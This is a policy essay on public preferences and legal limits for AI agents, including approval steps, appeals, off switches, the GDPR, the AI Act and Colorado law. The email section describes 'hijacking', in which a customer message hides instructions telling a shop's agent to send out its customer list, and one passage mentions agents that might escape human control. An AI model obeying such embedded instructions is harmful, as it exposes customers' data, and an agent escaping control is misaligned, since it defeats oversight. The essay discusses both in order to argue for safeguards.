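All of this favours giving people reasons and a way to respond over just having a human sign off. It also fits the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, in which people's trust fell when they learned they might not be able to contest a decision.

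### Majorities and people who want to delegate

A majority can want a rule for reasons that would not satisfy the people it affects. If most voters preferred human recruiters because they expected people like themselves to be favoured, no employer could offer that reason to a rejected applicant as a justification. Requiring acceptable reasons rules out such preferences, but only if someone finds out why people hold them.

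There is also the minority who would rather let the AI proceed. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much people differ on a related question. In its experiment, 1,649 US adults considered ten dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. In one, a user who has had a bad day at work and has little in savings asks an AI to write a letter resigning immediately. The AI could first take the user through the financial consequences or write the letter as requested.

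The five values were safety, honesty, helpfulness, equity and autonomy, which in this study means respecting the user's choices rather than letting the AI act alone. Safety was the top value for 32.6% of participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. Any rule that always put one value first would therefore conflict with the top priority of at least two-thirds of participants. They were recruited from the online panel Prolific to span the political spectrum, so the percentages aren't national estimates.

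Participants' answers were fairly consistent. Each participant faced every dilemma twice, the second time with the options reversed, and made the same choice about 79% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. Some probably remembered their earlier answers, since the session took about 14 minutes, but the variety in the results is still hard to dismiss as noise.

A law can accommodate this variety by giving applicants the right to request human review instead of making them all wait for a human's approval. A cautious default that users can change has a similar advantage when an agent handles their own affairs.

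### What people conclude after discussion

Deliberative forums partly address sceptics' objection that poll respondents haven't considered the question. In a Deliberative Poll, the method Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses, organisers survey participants before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts.

At the lab's November 2025 forum on AI agents, American and Indian participants were more open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to ask first. According to Meta, participants also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the forum's briefing materials.

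This is better evidence for an approval step than an ordinary poll provides. Participants had heard arguments on several sides, and the approval step made them willing to let agents do more, so they evidently didn't want it as a way of keeping agents out. The result is still a limited basis for law. Six companies with an interest in AI agents, including Meta, PayPal and Microsoft, took part in the initiative, and the findings were mainly about agents that people would use themselves. Job applicants who had discussed an employer's agent might have asked for something different, such as a reason for being rejected.

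An earlier forum came closer to their situation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people, including in work, health care and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of other influences, such as a news story in the same week. With only 52 Colorado participants, however, percentages for that group would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so only a very large shift in their opinion would be clear.

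Informed preferences are still preferences, and they can be mistaken or selfish. But a forum records the reasons that persuaded people as well as how many people held each view, and a legitimate limit has to be based on those reasons.

### Five kinds of limit

Requiring approval is only one way to restrict an agent. The table compares it with four others.

| Limit | Suits cases where... | Main weakness |
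|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | Actions are rare, serious and hard to undo | People stop reading the requests |
| Approval above a threshold | The possible harm grows with something measurable, such as money | Some serious harms cost nothing |
| Undo or appeal afterwards | Someone will notice a mistake and can reverse it | Many people never appeal |
| Prohibition | No safeguard would make the use acceptable | It also removes the benefits |
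| Off switch | An agent is causing harm and someone knows it | It repairs nothing |

Requiring approval before every action gives people the veto they seem to value, but people who get too many requests may start approving them without checking. Requiring approval only for purchases above a set amount reduces the number of requests. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month totaling $2,000, and only six of them, totaling $1,400, cost more than $50 each. A $50 threshold would produce six requests instead of 40 and still cover 70% of the money. It would also need a monthly cap, because the agent could otherwise spend a lot through small purchases without approval. A spending threshold also wouldn't catch actions that cost nothing but have serious consequences, such as sending a customer an insulting email.

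People also care about what happens after an AI makes a mistake. In the sixth Global Dialogues survey, 94% of those who used AI daily for work wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Three-quarters of participants considered automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes very important. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people may accept agents under "recoverable conditions", in which human judgment, transparency and recourse are available. If so, a reliable way to remedy mistakes might satisfy some of the demand for approval in advance.

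Appeals are the equivalent for decisions about people. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) observes that recent American proposals mostly regulate whole AI systems in advance. It argues for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people are entitled to fair procedures.

Such a right helps only those who use it. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* cites figures from the health-policy organisation KFF on private Medicare plans in the United States, which often require approval before paying for treatment. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded. For every 1,000 refusals, that means 115 were appealed, about 93 were reversed, and nobody re-examined the other 885. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so most of the 885 may have been correct.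 But if a quarter were wrong, about 220 people would have gone without treatment they were owed, more than twice as many as won their appeals. In the invented recruitment example, appeals at these rates would correct only about four of the AI's 40 mistaken rejections.

The figures cover refusals in general, whether by people or automated systems. They suggest that a right to appeal should come with other measures, such as a notice explaining how to appeal and an automatic check of a random sample of refusals.

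Prohibition is the hardest limit to justify because it leaves no room for people who would accept a use with safeguards. Two arguments for it don't rely on how many people dislike the use in question. Mitchell and colleagues defend prohibiting agents that write their own code and might escape human control, and Huq's reasoning supports a narrower prohibition on using machines for judgments that no data can inform.

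An off switch is the least controversial of the five, and 86% of likely US voters wanted a guaranteed one for the most powerful AI. But it can't recover money that an agent has already spent, and it is of little use to a government that has become dependent on AI, a danger that Wuttke and colleagues identified. A tax office that had replaced its assessors might keep a faulty system running because it could not collect tax without it. An off switch is therefore worth having only if there is a way to manage without the agent.

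### One agent with three jobs

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop in Lyon uses an agent to order parts, answer customers' email and screen 80 applicants for a mechanic's job. The table shows the limits that most naturally follow from each of the four views.

| View | Ordering parts | Answering email | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say | She approves large orders | She approves refunds and promises | She makes every decision herself |
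| Familiarity | A spending cap that rises as orders go well | She approves replies for the first few weeks, then checks a log | The agent only advises at first and does more if its advice proves sound |
| Bounded delegation | She chooses the amount above which it must ask | It answers routine questions and passes on complaints | It sorts the applications, she decides, and applicants can ask for a review |
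| Sceptical | Whatever she likes | Whatever she likes, as long as customers' data are safe | Rules based on tested error rates and on what applicants are owed, not on polls |

The four views hardly conflict over bicycle parts. She is spending her own money, and a supplier can usually take back an unwanted box of brake pads. Under all four, she would decide how much to delegate, and a law could reasonably require only that agents offer that choice.

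Email is harder because other people's interests are involved. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "hijacking", in which an outsider instructs an agent to hand over confidential information. A message that looks like a question about tyres could contain instructions to send out the shop's customer list. The owner may be willing to take that risk, but her customers never agreed to it. They have good reason to want a limit that she can't switch off, such as a block on sending their details to a new address without her approval. This rule is easier to justify than many popular ones, even though few people have told a pollster that they want it.

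The four views have different implications for screening job applicants. Under the final-say view, the owner would decide each case, which at five minutes per application would take her nearly seven hours. That is practical for one job in a small shop, but much less so for a supermarket chain with 100,000 applicants. A supporter of the familiarity view would expect applicants to get used to automated screening and would let the agent do more as its record improved. But the owner never finds out how the people she rejected would have done, so the agent could build up an excellent record while turning away good mechanics.

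The agent might be fairer than she is in some respects. Mitchell and colleagues note that mood and hunger don't sway an agent as they do a person. But they also note that language models can be highly inconsistent, and that treating everyone the same can disadvantage those who need more help. An applicant with a two-year gap in her work history from illness may want someone to consider the reason for it.

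The bounded-delegation view seems to offer the most defensible rule. The owner can use the agent to sort the applications, but she must tell applicants that she is doing so, decide herself whom to reject, and reconsider when someone gives her a reason to. Each requirement meets a need an applicant could have, and none assumes that the agent sorts badly. Much of this rule matches the polls, in which most people want employers to disclose their use of AI and want a human to make the decision. For a much larger employer, a right to a prompt human review might do more good than requiring an approval that nobody has time to give properly.

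### What the law requires

European law already gives the shop's applicants some protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes exceptions based on contracts, national legislation and consent. In some of these cases, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The article also finds similar rights in several US states' consumer laws and in China's 2021 law on personal information.

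Article 22 is closer to a right to a human decision than to a rule requiring approval of everything an agent does. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticises the lack of guidance on what counts as a significant effect and on how to judge the quality of a human review. The word "solely" also leaves it unclear whether a decision counts as automated when a human barely reviews it, as with the manager who takes three seconds over each applicant. If her click were enough to make the decision human, Article 22 would provide very little of what people seem to want from it.

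The European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the rewrite would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, seemed reluctant. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text appeared to have removed the change to the article's structure.

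The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position. The changes were still a proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

Other parts of the package could affect people's ability to challenge a decision. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights at work. A decision is much harder to contest when people can't find out what information went into it.

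The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The article covers two of the five kinds of limit, an off switch and the power to reverse a result, but it does not require a human to approve each decision.

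That duty does not apply yet. The Parliament approved amendments on 16 June 2026 that, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), aim to make it easier for companies to comply while keeping the law's main provisions. They are now in force and postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products. Until those rules apply, the applicants in Lyon have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

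American law is more fragmented. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a computer-generated risk score cannot be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI in important decisions about people, then delayed its effective date from February to June 2026 while lawmakers considered changes.

The proposed changes show how the work of handling appeals can shape a right. Colorado's 2024 law seemed to give people an unlimited right to appeal to whoever was using the AI. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would occupy most of their staff. A working group therefore recommended allowing human review only where it was "commercially reasonable". It also wanted organisations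 to explain AI's part in a decision in plain language, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). An exception for cost is understandable for trivial decisions. But a company that rejects thousands of people could use it to argue that it has too many applicants to reconsider any of them, even though they are the applicants most likely to need a review.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals still pending in early December. All three would set up evaluations of the most advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. These measures address the public's wish for control over powerful AI more directly than its wish for a say in hiring decisions or purchases. One of the proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against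 third parties. A customer whose details the shop's agent had leaked could then hold the developer responsible, even though the law had not required anyone to approve the email.
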